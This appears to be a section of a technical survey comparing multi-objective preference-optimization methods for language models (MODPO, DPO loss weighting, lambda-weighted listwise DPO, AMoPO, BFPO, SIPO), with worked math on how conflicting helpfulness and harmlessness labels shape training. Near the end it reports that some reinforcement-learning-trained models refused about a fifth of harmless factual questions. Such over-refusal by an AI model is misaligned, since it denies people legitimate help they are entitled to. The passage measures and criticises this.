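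In question answering, Zhou and colleagues gave the preference objective weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so the multiplier never exceeded 9. In the safety experiments, they used the harmlessness model for a weight of zero. A developer with comparisons on both objectives could also keep the multiplier at 1 or below by always treating the more heavily weighted objective as the main one, which requires one extra margin model. The random-label loss avoids the division but requires a reward model for every objective.

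### Rewards that do not add up

MODPO also inherits the assumption that preferences combine as a weighted sum. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which proposes an offline method that selects training data near the Pareto front, raises two objections to this assumption. Very different responses can receive the same weighted score, which makes the training signal ambiguous, and where the front curves inward, weighted sums select only its endpoints.

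The request for an official's home address illustrates both. In this example, with invented scores, giving the private address scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and the compromise of giving a public office address scores 0.4 on each. With equal weights, the private address and the refusal each score 0.5 overall, and the office address scores 0.4. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the private address 42% of the time, refuses 42% of the time and gives the office address 16% of the time. Its average score is about 0.48 on both objectives, higher than the office address's 0.4. These averages hide how often the policy discloses a home address, and even a perfectly accurate margin model would not fix the problem.

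Scoring each response by the lower of its two rewards would favor the compromise, which the optimal policy would then give about 96% of the time. The standard MODPO derivation cannot use this rule because it isolates the main reward by subtraction and division, and the larger of two rewards cannot be recovered from their minimum. Even for a nonlinear rule that can be inverted, $\beta \log Z(x)$ would sit inside the inverse function and generally would not cancel between the two responses. The random-label loss, however, accepts any score for a response, so a developer could compute the minimum first and use the result as the margin. Zhou and colleagues' derivation permits this, although their experiments used only weighted sums.

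*Projection Optimization* (2025) handles nonlinear combinations of rewards by solving a series of linear problems. Each problem projects the reward vector onto a direction, which serves as the weight vector. The offline version also guards against errors in the rewards. It fits the reward models to the comparisons while penalizing rewards that give the best policy a high value, rather than fitting the models first and freezing them. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the penalty favors those that give the best policy a lower value. MODPO makes no comparable correction, because its margin models are fixed before policy training begins. Using MODPO to solve the linear problems would also require training a new policy for each direction.

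## Adding up one DPO loss per objective

A developer who has preference pairs for every objective can do without MODPO's margin models. DPO loss weighting computes an ordinary DPO loss on each objective's dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$, multiplies it by that objective's weight and trains on the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LW}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}_i)$$

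The method needs no reward model, and small weights cause no trouble because the loss never divides by them. Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline in their safety experiments but not in question answering, where comparison data exist only for overall preference.

The formula resembles linear scalarization, but it sums losses and not rewards, and the policy that minimizes it is generally not $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$.

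### Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds

Suppose that raters have judged the same pairs on every objective. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p_i$ be the probability that a rater who judges objective $i$ prefers $y_1$. With the log-ratio difference $\Delta_\theta$ taken for $y_1$ over $y_2$, $q = \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)$ is the probability of that choice according to the policy's implicit rewards. The expected loss on the pair is

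$$-\sum_i w_i \big[p_i \log q + (1-p_i)\log(1-q)\big] = -\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q), \qquad \bar p = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

The right-hand side is the loss for a single objective on which raters prefer $y_1$ with probability $\bar p$, and it reaches its minimum at $q = \bar p$. Loss weighting therefore averages the preference probabilities and then converts the result into a reward gap. Scalarization does this in the opposite order. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each objective's reward gap is the log-odds $\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and scalarization averages those:

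$$\beta \Delta_{\text{LW}} = \log \frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \qquad \beta \Delta_{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_i w_i \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

For two equally weighted objectives, if 99% of raters prefer $y_1$ on one and 40% prefer it on the other, the pair's log-odds are 4.60 and −0.41.

| | Loss weighting | Linear scalarization |
|---|---|---|
| Combined log-odds | 0.82 | 2.09 |
| Matching preference probability | 0.695 | 0.89 |
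| Change in the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ from the reference model, at $\beta = 0.5$ | 5 times | 66 times |

### Strong preferences lose influence

If the 99% on the first objective rises to 99.9%, the scalarized log-odds rise from 2.09 to 3.25, but the log-odds under loss weighting rise only from 0.82 to 0.84. The log-odds under loss weighting can never exceed 0.85, because the average probability is only 0.70 even when raters are unanimous on the first objective. A small change in an objective's reward gap shifts $\bar p$ in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.24 at 40% and about 0.01 at 99%. At equal weights, a small increase in the reward gap therefore shifts $\bar p$ 24 times as much on the objective where raters are split as on the one where they nearly agree.

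With two equally weighted objectives, this weakens the combined preference but never reverses it. Unequal weights can reverse it. In the same example, scalarization favors $y_1$ once the first objective's weight exceeds 0.08, but loss weighting does so only above 0.17. With three objectives, a reversal can happen even at equal weights. If 99% of raters prefer $y_1$ on safety and 20% prefer it on each of two stylistic objectives, scalarization favors $y_1$ but loss weighting favors $y_2$.

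*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about raters who differ in ways the dataset does not record. Fitting one reward to their comparisons gives extreme preferences less weight than averaging their utilities would. The paper notes that this can also be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For a safety objective, though, developers often most want to keep the near-unanimous judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned rules for collective decisions, warns that this kind of averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences.

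The two targets are nearly equal when raters are close to evenly split, because $\sigma$ is nearly linear there. For probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40, the targets are combined log-odds of 0.20 and 0.22.

Most datasets hold only one label per pair and objective, and a network that memorizes those labels treats each $p_i$ as 0 or 1. When two objectives conflict on a pair, $\bar p$ is therefore the weight of the objective that favors $y_1$. A weight of 0.8 gives a target log-odds of 1.39 whether that objective's preference is strong or weak.

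### Prompts with three or more responses

A policy can match $\bar p$ on an isolated pair but may not be able to match it on every pair at once. Suppose response A beats B by 4 reward points on the first objective, and B and C tie. On the second objective, A and B tie, and B beats C by 4. At equal weights, the target log-odds under loss weighting are 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C and 4 for A over C. No policy satisfies all three, because the first two imply 2.10 for A over C. Scalarization gives targets of 2, 2 and 4, which are consistent.

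The policy is necessarily a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to conflicting labels ranks responses by their Borda score, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The paper considers annotators who disagree, but the same mathematics applies to objectives if each has a share of the votes equal to its weight.

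A Borda score depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks higher. This dependence remains even with unlimited samples. The scalarized optimum does not depend on the mix.

When a network has limited capacity, DPO's result can also depend on how often each pair of responses is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with one objective and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response the highest probability, 0.48. With five comparisons for each of the two pairs that include the best response and fifty for the remaining pair, its probability falls to 0.21, the lowest of the three.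 Summing losses over several datasets makes such imbalances more likely, because each dataset may sample different kinds of response.

### Datasets that contain different pairs

When the datasets overlap only partly, $\bar p$ also depends on how common a pair is in each. If $f_i$ is the pair's share of the examples in $\mathcal{D}_i$, the minimizer for the pair becomes

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i \, p_i}{\sum_i w_i f_i}$$

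The effective weight is therefore $w_i f_i$, not $w_i$. If the pair in the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40 is three times as common in the second dataset, nominally equal weights act as 0.25 and 0.75, and the target log-odds fall from 0.82 to 0.19.

If the datasets have no pairs in common and the policy is flexible enough, the weights do not change the optimal policy. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by a single positive weight $w_i$, which does not move its minimum, so the policy would fit the full helpfulness gap on the helpfulness pairs and the full harmlessness gap on the harmlessness pairs. In practice the weights have some effect, because the network generalizes between similar prompts and training stops before reaching the minimum. But a developer who raises the harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 0.8 cannot tell in advance how much the model's behavior will change.

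This outcome may be what the developer wants if the helpfulness data consist of ordinary requests and the harmlessness data of provocative ones, since the model would be helpful on the first and careful on the second. It is a problem for prompts that resemble both. MODPO avoids this problem because its margin models score the main objective's pairs on all the other objectives, so every pair reflects the whole weighted sum.

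Zhou and colleagues tested loss weighting on BeaverTails comparisons that they had relabeled with existing reward models, which let them measure the true rewards. MODPO consistently produced better fronts than loss weighting at both $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. They attribute part of its advantage to learning one objective at a time, whereas loss weighting learns from two noisy sets of labels at once. The difference in targets is another plausible cause, because when a policy does not maximize any weighted sum of the rewards, another policy can usually earn more reward at the same KL divergence. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it covers only one task and one 7-billion-parameter model.

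### Lambda-weighted listwise DPO

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, extend loss weighting from pairs to lists. Each prompt has $N$ candidate responses, and each objective $k$ has a distribution $p^{(k)}$ over them that expresses how strongly it favors each one. The weights, here called $\lambda$, mix these distributions into a single target:

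$$p^{\lambda}(y_j \mid x) = \sum_{k} \lambda_k \, p^{(k)}(y_j \mid x), \qquad P_\theta(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \big(\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between $p^\lambda$ and $P_\theta$, the distribution over the list given by the policy's implicit rewards. Sun and colleagues derive this loss by adding up one listwise loss per objective and swapping the order of the sums. With two candidates, it reduces to averaging probabilities as described above.

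With longer lists, the method can favor responses that one objective nearly rules out. Return to the request for an official's home address, with new invented numbers:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mixture at equal weights | Scalarized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private address | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.28 |
| Public office address | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

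The last column uses the logarithm of each probability as a reward, so the weighted sum becomes a geometric mean. The office address ranks first in that column and last in the mixture. A small $\beta$ magnifies the difference, because the optimal policy is proportional to the reference model times the target raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Sun and colleagues used, the policy from the mixture discloses the private address 93% of the time. The policy from the scalarized target gives the office address more than 99% of the time.

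For each prompt, the developer can specify $\lambda$ or sample it uniformly from all possible weight vectors. Sun and colleagues say that sampling lets one model learn a continuous range of trade-offs, which users can then select by changing $\lambda$. Their formulas do not support this, because the policy receives only the prompt, so its output cannot depend on $\lambda$. Since the loss is linear in $\lambda$, its average over uniformly sampled weights equals the loss at equal weights, and sampling only adds noise.

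The same reasoning applies to their learned scheduler, which samples more promising weightings more often. It fits a quadratic function with 15 coefficients to five observations, each consisting of a weighting and the benchmark accuracy it produced. It then uses the function to score ten random candidate weightings. The resulting sampling probabilities range only from 0.08 to 0.11. On average, this amounts to fixed weights of about 0.20 on helpfulness, 0.23 on honesty, 0.32 on instruction following and 0.25 on fluency.

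Sun and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several responses to each prompt on several criteria. Average accuracy across six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 43.7% with DPO to 46.2% on the smallest Llama model, from 58.4% to 63.3% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and from 60.5% to 61.5% on Qwen2 7B. With the learned scheduler, the smallest Llama reached 46.8%.

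Most of that gain probably comes from the lists rather than the mixing. On the smallest Llama, listwise training on a single objective already reached 45.5% to 45.8%. The mixture's remaining lead comes from WSC273, a pronoun resolution test with only 273 questions. Without it, all four single-objective runs have a higher average than the equal mixture. The experiments also include no other multi-objective method and do not measure helpfulness or honesty directly, so they offer little evidence about trade-offs.

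### AMoPO

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, drop the reference model as well. They build on SimPO, which takes the policy's average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. For each dimension $k$, a template turns the prompt $x$ into a version $x_k$ that tells the model to focus on that dimension and includes the response's score on it. The scores for helpfulness and correctness come with the training data, HelpSteer2, and GPT-4o supplied those for instruction following. Liu and colleagues also show a fourth template that combines all three. The loss is

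$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMoPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \alpha_k \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x_k) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\alpha_k$ is the dimension's weight. Unlike ordinary loss weighting, this uses the same preferred response in every term. The scores enter only through the prompts, so two dimensions never pull a pair in opposite directions inside the loss.

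The training procedure sets the weights itself. For each dimension, it computes the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the tokens of the recorded responses. It then draws a number from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and a softmax converts the draws into positive weights that sum to one. Dimensions on which the policy is more confident tend to get slightly more weight. For example, if two dimensions have means of 0.7 and 0.6 and the draws equal the means, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. Much of the variation in the weights is therefore random, and the weights don't reflect what a user wants.

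Liu and colleagues compared AMoPO with seven other methods on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard columns show win rates against GPT-4, and the MT-Bench column shows ratings out of 10.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SimPO | 56.1 | 64.2 | 8.50 |
| 7B, MODPO | 52.8 | 63.4 | 8.57 |
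| 7B, AMoPO with fixed weights | 57.6 | 65.2 | 8.44 |
| 7B, AMoPO | 58.5 | 64.4 | 8.63 |
| 14B, SimPO | 58.6 | 67.8 | 8.90 |
| 14B, MODPO | 55.7 | 68.8 | 8.72 |
| 14B, AMoPO with fixed weights | 63.6 | 72.8 | 8.97 |
| 14B, AMoPO | 63.9 | 73.4 | 9.0 |
| 32B, AMoPO with fixed weights | 65.3 | 88.4 | 9.1 |
| 32B, AMoPO | 69.3 | 92.0 | 9.3 |

At 14 billion parameters, AMoPO keeps nearly all of its lead when its weights are fixed and equal. The adaptive weights help more at 32 billion, but Liu and colleagues did not run MODPO or any other method at that size for comparison.

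The paper's headline claim is that AMoPO outperforms existing methods by 28.5%. That figure is the average of 14 relative improvements, one over each of seven baselines at 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each improvement is itself the average of the relative gains on three benchmarks. The improvements over ORPO, another method without a reference model, are 163.5% and 122.0%. The 7-billion-parameter ORPO model won only 13.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 45.2% for the released Qwen model it was trained from, so this training run had made the model much worse. Without ORPO, the average improvement is about 9.5%. The improvements over MODPO are 4.4% and 8.2%.

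These benchmarks measure overall quality, which a method can improve without trading one objective against another. Liu and colleagues also evaluated conflicting objectives. At 14 billion parameters, AMoPO scored 3.59 out of 4 for helpfulness and gave safe responses 85% of the time, compared with 3.53 and 84% for MODPO. They ran MODPO at only one weighting, 0.5, so these results don't compare the methods' Pareto fronts.

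### The case for and against summed losses

Loss weighting is one of the simplest ways to train on multiple objectives. It adds no stage to DPO and uses no reward model, whose errors could distort the policy. Each objective enters the loss as a probability between 0 and 1, so an objective with widely spread rewards cannot dominate the others, whereas it can in a weighted sum of rewards. When an objective's reward model would be poor, these advantages may matter more than reaching the scalarized optimum exactly.

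The drawback is that the weights no longer set a fixed trade-off between objectives, as they do under scalarization. The trade-off changes with how decisively raters judged the pair and how often each dataset includes it. Lambda-weighted DPO has the same problem, and its sampled weightings average out to a single weighting. AMoPO sets the weights without user input. A developer can still train several models with different weights and pick one by its measured behavior, but a user who asks for 80% harmlessness can't be sure of getting the trade-off that number implies.

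## Preference pairs whose labels disagree across objectives

A preference pair has conflicting labels when at least two objectives favor different responses, as helpfulness and harmlessness do when a user asks for an official's home address. DPO loss weighting trains on both labels, so its two loss terms push the log-ratio difference $\Delta_\theta$ in opposite directions.

### The gradient on one pair

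For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $Y_k = 1$ if objective $k$ prefers $y_1$ and $Y_k = 0$ if it prefers $y_2$. As before, $q = \sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$ is the policy's own preference for $y_1$. The gradient of objective $k$'s DPO loss is $(q - Y_k)\,\beta\nabla\Delta_\theta$. Only the number in front depends on the objective, so the weighted sum is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{LW}} = (q - W)\,\beta\nabla\Delta_\theta, \qquad W = \sum_k w_k Y_k$$

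where $W$ is the total weight of the objectives that favor $y_1$. Training starts from the reference model, where $q = 0.5$. The table shows the initial pull toward $y_1$ when the first of two objectives favors $y_1$ and the second favors $y_2$.

| Weight on the first objective | Pull from the first | Pull from the second | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
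| 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

If both objectives favored $y_1$, the pull would be 0.5 whatever the weights. A conflicting pair with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore starts with a fifth of that pull.

At equal weights, the conflicting pair has no initial effect, but it counteracts later changes. If training on similar pairs raises $\beta\Delta_\theta$ to 1, then $q = 0.73$ and the conflicting pair's gradient pushes $\beta\Delta_\theta$ back toward 0 with a strength of 0.23. This pulls the policy toward the reference model's odds between the two responses, even if those odds have no good basis.

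The weighted sum of the two losses on a conflicting pair always has a minimum, at $q = W$. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) overstates the problem by describing the losses as exact negatives of each other. If they were, they would cancel at equal weights, and at any other weighting training would push $\Delta_\theta$ without limit. At $\beta\Delta_\theta = 2$, for example, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, and the second objective's gradient is about seven times as large as the first's.

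When the labels agree, $W$ is 1 or 0 whatever the weights are. So if every pair has a label for every objective, the weights can affect the summed loss only through conflicting pairs.

### How often labels disagree

Conflicts are easy to count when annotators judge the same responses on every objective. Li and colleagues say this is common because it simplifies the annotators' work. BeaverTails has this form, as does PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset of about 82,000 examples that also records whether each response is safe. HelpSteer, designed for fine-tuning conditioned on scores, instead has ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer has to turn the ratings into pairs and decide how to handle ties.

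Li and colleagues measured these conflict rates:

| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.9% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.9% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.9% |
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.8% |

Adding objectives to the same pairs never lowers the conflict rate, because a pair whose labels already conflict will still conflict after another label is added. Two unrelated labels would conflict on half of the pairs, so the BeaverTails figure means that knowing which response is more helpful is almost no help in predicting which is safer. (Li and colleagues' link for BeaverTails leads to files named PKU-SafeRLHF, so the figure may describe that dataset.) Five unrelated labels would conflict on 94% of pairs, far more than the 18% in HelpSteer.

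Ties probably explain part of HelpSteer's low rate. For training, Li and colleagues kept only correctness and verbosity and removed every pair tied on either, which left 970 pairs. They later drew 582 conflicting pairs from HelpSteer, which suggests a conflict rate near 60% without ties.

Label noise also inflates the disagreement rates. Crowdworkers often disagree about BeaverTails comparisons even on a single objective, so a pair's helpfulness and harmlessness labels could differ even if the same response were always better on both objectives.

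### What conflicts do to the front

To isolate the effect of conflicting pairs, Li and colleagues drew equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained Alpaca-7B with MODPO and with DPO soups, which train one model per objective and average their parameters. The Pareto fronts got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose, and the decline was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. At 90%, the DPO soups front was close to the model's performance before preference training. A stronger Llama-2 model showed the same pattern on BeaverTails.

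Fewer conflicts also narrowed the fronts, so changing the weights had less effect on the model's behavior. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because removing conflicts makes the data less varied. For DPO soups, a simpler explanation is that at 0% conflict the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets contain the same pairs with the same labels, so the two models are nearly identical and averaging them in any proportion gives nearly the same result.

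At 90% disagreement, one dataset is nearly the other with its labels reversed. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) compared the changes to a model's parameters produced by original and reversed labels. The changes had cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Averaging two equally large changes with those similarities gives a change only 38% to 52% as large, which would explain why models in the middle of the front end up near their starting point.

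The experiment therefore shows that a model learns less from a fixed number of pairs when more of them have conflicting labels. A developer may still have reason to include such pairs, because the 0% fronts give users little to choose from.

### Trade-offs, near-ties and phrasing

Conflicting pairs also differ in what a model can learn from them. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of responses from trained models. The differences below are the first response's reward-model scores minus the second's, and a higher harmlessness score means a safer response.

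| Request | First response | Second response | Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | Declines | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| Help with a phishing website | Declines and offers lawful guidance | Declines | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| A senator's home address | Declines | Declines with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 |
| Emotional manipulation | Declines | Declines in other words | +1.98 | −2.62 |

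Vu and colleagues call the first two conflicts informative. In the address case, the policy has to give up one objective for the other. In the phishing case, lawful guidance raises helpfulness far more than it lowers harmlessness, so most weightings favor it. They call the last two uninformative, because both responses are refusals and the disagreement reflects only their phrasing.

The size of the helpfulness gap identifies only some of the uninformative pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the higher-scoring response wins 56% of the time when the gap is 0.25, so the label is close to random. The gap between the two manipulation refusals is 1.98, which gives the same winner 88% of the time, so their labels would conflict consistently. A developer who filtered out only near-ties would keep that pair.

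Vu and colleagues' own method, OGC-DPO, does not classify conflicts. It chooses which labels to buy when annotation is expensive, and it treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate purchase. In each round:

1. The policy generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 candidate pairs.
2. For each objective, a small model trained on the labels bought so far estimates $p_k$, the probability that the objective favors the first response.
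3. The method computes $|q - p_k|$, the expected strength of the update, and multiplies it by a measure of how much the update's direction differs from those already covered for that objective.
4. It buys the highest-scoring label, lowers the scores of similar candidates for the same objective, and repeats until it has bought 300 labels.
5. The policy trains on the new labels, using a rule from Chen and colleagues for combining gradients that conflict.

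The first round buys labels at random because the estimators have nothing to learn from yet.

Clear conflicts tend to score well without special treatment. If one objective favors a response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, any value of $q$ is at least 0.35 away from one of them. If both probabilities are near 0.5, a policy at 0.5 is close to both, and neither label is very useful. However, learning never reduces a conflict's score to zero, because no policy can satisfy both objectives. Only the novelty measure stops the method from repeatedly requesting labels for the same disagreement. The method also cannot detect when a consistent preference between two refusals is only about phrasing.

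Without a filter, conflicts made up 50% to 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. These are not base rates for the datasets, because the selector favors conflicts and the reward models that supplied the labels almost never produce exact ties.

### Dropping conflicting pairs

The simplest remedy is to train only on pairs whose labels agree. Vu and colleagues tested this by excluding conflicting pairs from selection and using the same budget for other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The drops were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

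This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found higher fronts when conflicts were rarer, but the experiments differ. Li and colleagues used recorded responses and compared whole fronts, while Vu and colleagues used fresh responses from the current policy and measured a single equally weighted policy. Vu and colleagues also selected conflicts that should change the policy, whereas a random sample of BeaverTails contains many that reflect noise. Selected conflicts may therefore help on balance while random ones hurt. However, Vu and colleagues excluded all conflicts at once and did not test removing only the uninformative ones. They also used the same reward models to label the training pairs and score the results, so their experiment may understate the damage from noisy human labels.

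With a summed loss and fully labeled pairs, dropping all conflicting pairs also leaves the weights with no effect, because they influence training only through those pairs. Average reward does not capture this loss of control. On BeaverTails, dropping the conflicting pairs would also discard more than half of the data.

A milder version is down-weighting, where the developer multiplies the loss on a conflicting pair by a factor below one. This leaves the pair's own target at $q = W$ but makes it easier for other pairs to override. The summed loss already does something similar, since at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 a conflicting pair has a fifth of its normal influence. A uniform factor would weaken the address conflict and the disagreement between two refusals by the same proportion. To treat them differently, the developer needs some measure of what is at stake, such as the reward scores that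 MODPO already uses for its margin.

### Ranking safety above helpfulness

A developer can instead merge each pair's labels into one before training with ordinary DPO. Safe-first labeling does this by using a judgment of whether each response is safe. The more helpful response is labeled as preferred if both are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise.

This rule handles all four of Vu and colleagues' examples sensibly if a classifier marks every refusal as safe. The refusal ranks above the response that gives the home address, and lawful guidance ranks above a bare refusal. The two pairs of refusals no longer conflict, because small differences in harmlessness between safe responses don't count. Those pairs are then ranked only by their helpfulness labels, which may themselves be noise.

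Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, extend this idea to four levels. Their method, BFPO, ranks helpful and safe responses first, followed by unhelpful but safe ones, then harmful but unhelpful ones. Responses that are both harmful and helpful come last, since detailed instructions for causing harm are worse than vague ones. For a pair in which $y^{h}$ is the more helpful response and $y^{l}$ the less helpful one, BFPO computes the label

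$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}\,I(y^{h}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(y^{l}) - \alpha$$

where $I$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives four possible values:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative label means the policy should favor the less helpful response. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's log-ratio difference and $g/\tau$, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The paper's text recommends a negative $\alpha$ for separating unsafe responses, but that would make the third label positive, so the policy would be trained to favor the more helpful of two harmful answers.

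Zhang and colleagues prove that without the shift by $\alpha$, and with pairs drawn from the policy itself, this loss has the same optimum as RLHF with a particular reward. Let $S$ be the probability that a response is safe, $H$ the probability that it is more helpful than another response from the policy, and $\bar S$ the policy's average safety. The reward is $(S + \bar S)(H + \tfrac{1}{2})$. Carrying $\alpha = 0.5$ through the same proof changes it, up to a constant, to

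$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}S + (S + \bar S - 1)\,H$$

Safe responses score at least 0.5 and unsafe ones at most 0, so every safe response outranks every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe response and lowers the score of an unsafe one. The formula has no weight that a user could change.

In a toy test with four possible responses, BFPO recovered the intended order, while DPO trained on the helpfulness ranking recovered only that ranking. Zhang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares BFPO with DPO and with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss, as BFPO does, but gives every pair the same target. When the baselines were trained on mixed data, the winning response in each pair was the safer one in the safety data and the more helpful one in the helpfulness data.

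| Method and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, mixed data | 13.3 | 95.2% |

BFPO nearly matches the safety of training on safety data alone while remaining helpful. But IPO achieves most of BFPO's improvement over DPO without BFPO's labels. BFPO also draws equal numbers of examples from the two datasets in each step. Without this balancing and with $\alpha = 0$, its share of harmless responses falls to 88.8%, slightly below IPO's, although its AlpacaEval score rises to 15.6.

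A second experiment gives stronger support for the labels. Zhang and colleagues further trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model already trained on preferences, using 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from it. Automatic models supplied the safety and helpfulness labels. BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 63% to 89%, while DPO raised it to 74% and IPO to 73%.

Liang and colleagues compared BFPO with plain safe-first DPO on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated safe-first DPO higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness on all three. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmlessness scores were 6.5 for safe-first DPO and 5.9 for BFPO, while two reinforcement learning methods scored 8.4 and 8.6. Models trained with those two methods also refused 19% to 21% of harmless factual questions, compared with about 7% for the two DPO-style methods. Liang and colleagues replaced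 BFPO's squared loss with a DPO-style loss and mostly ran each method once, so the comparison is weak evidence against the original BFPO, but it suggests that BFPO's four-level ranking adds little to the simpler safe-first rule.

Liang and colleagues object that a ranking chosen in advance may introduce an unwanted bias and locks the model into one trade-off. A user who would accept slightly less safety for a little more helpfulness can't adjust the balance, because the merged labels contain only the developer's decision. The threshold for calling a response safe becomes a hidden weight, and changing it requires relabeling the data and retraining. Both rules also treat a mildly inappropriate joke and instructions for a weapon as equally unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that BFPO depends on particular label formats and leave extensions beyond two objectives to future work.

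### Generating a response that is better on every objective

Li and colleagues try to remove the conflict by adding a third response. If A is more helpful than B but less harmless, and C beats both on both objectives, then a developer can train on C over A and C over B without giving contradictory labels. Their method, SIPO, has the model generate C itself, in the following steps:

1. **Initial training.** DPO trains one policy per objective on the original data, conflicts included.
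2. **Sampling.** For each conflicting prompt, the policies generate responses together at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The decoding method, MOD, combines their next-token scores according to the weights.
3. **Refinement.** The model writes suggestions for making each response safer and more helpful, or more correct and detailed on HelpSteer, and then rewrites the response. The policy trained for harmlessness or correctness writes the suggestions.
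4. **Filtering.** The single-objective policies and averages of their parameters act as implicit reward models. A response passes only if all of them score it above both originals. If several pass, SIPO keeps the one with the highest average.
5. **Fine-tuning.** Each policy trains with DPO on the new response against the originals. Its own earlier version is the reference model, and an extra term keeps the new response likely.

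SIPO produced 2,102 usable responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs and 369 from 582 HelpSteer pairs. On Llama-2-7B, its fronts were clearly above those of MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting on both datasets. Part of that lead comes from MOD, the decoding method SIPO uses to generate its final answers, since MOD alone beat all three methods. SIPO still improved on MOD, mostly in helpfulness on BeaverTails and in both objectives on HelpSteer.

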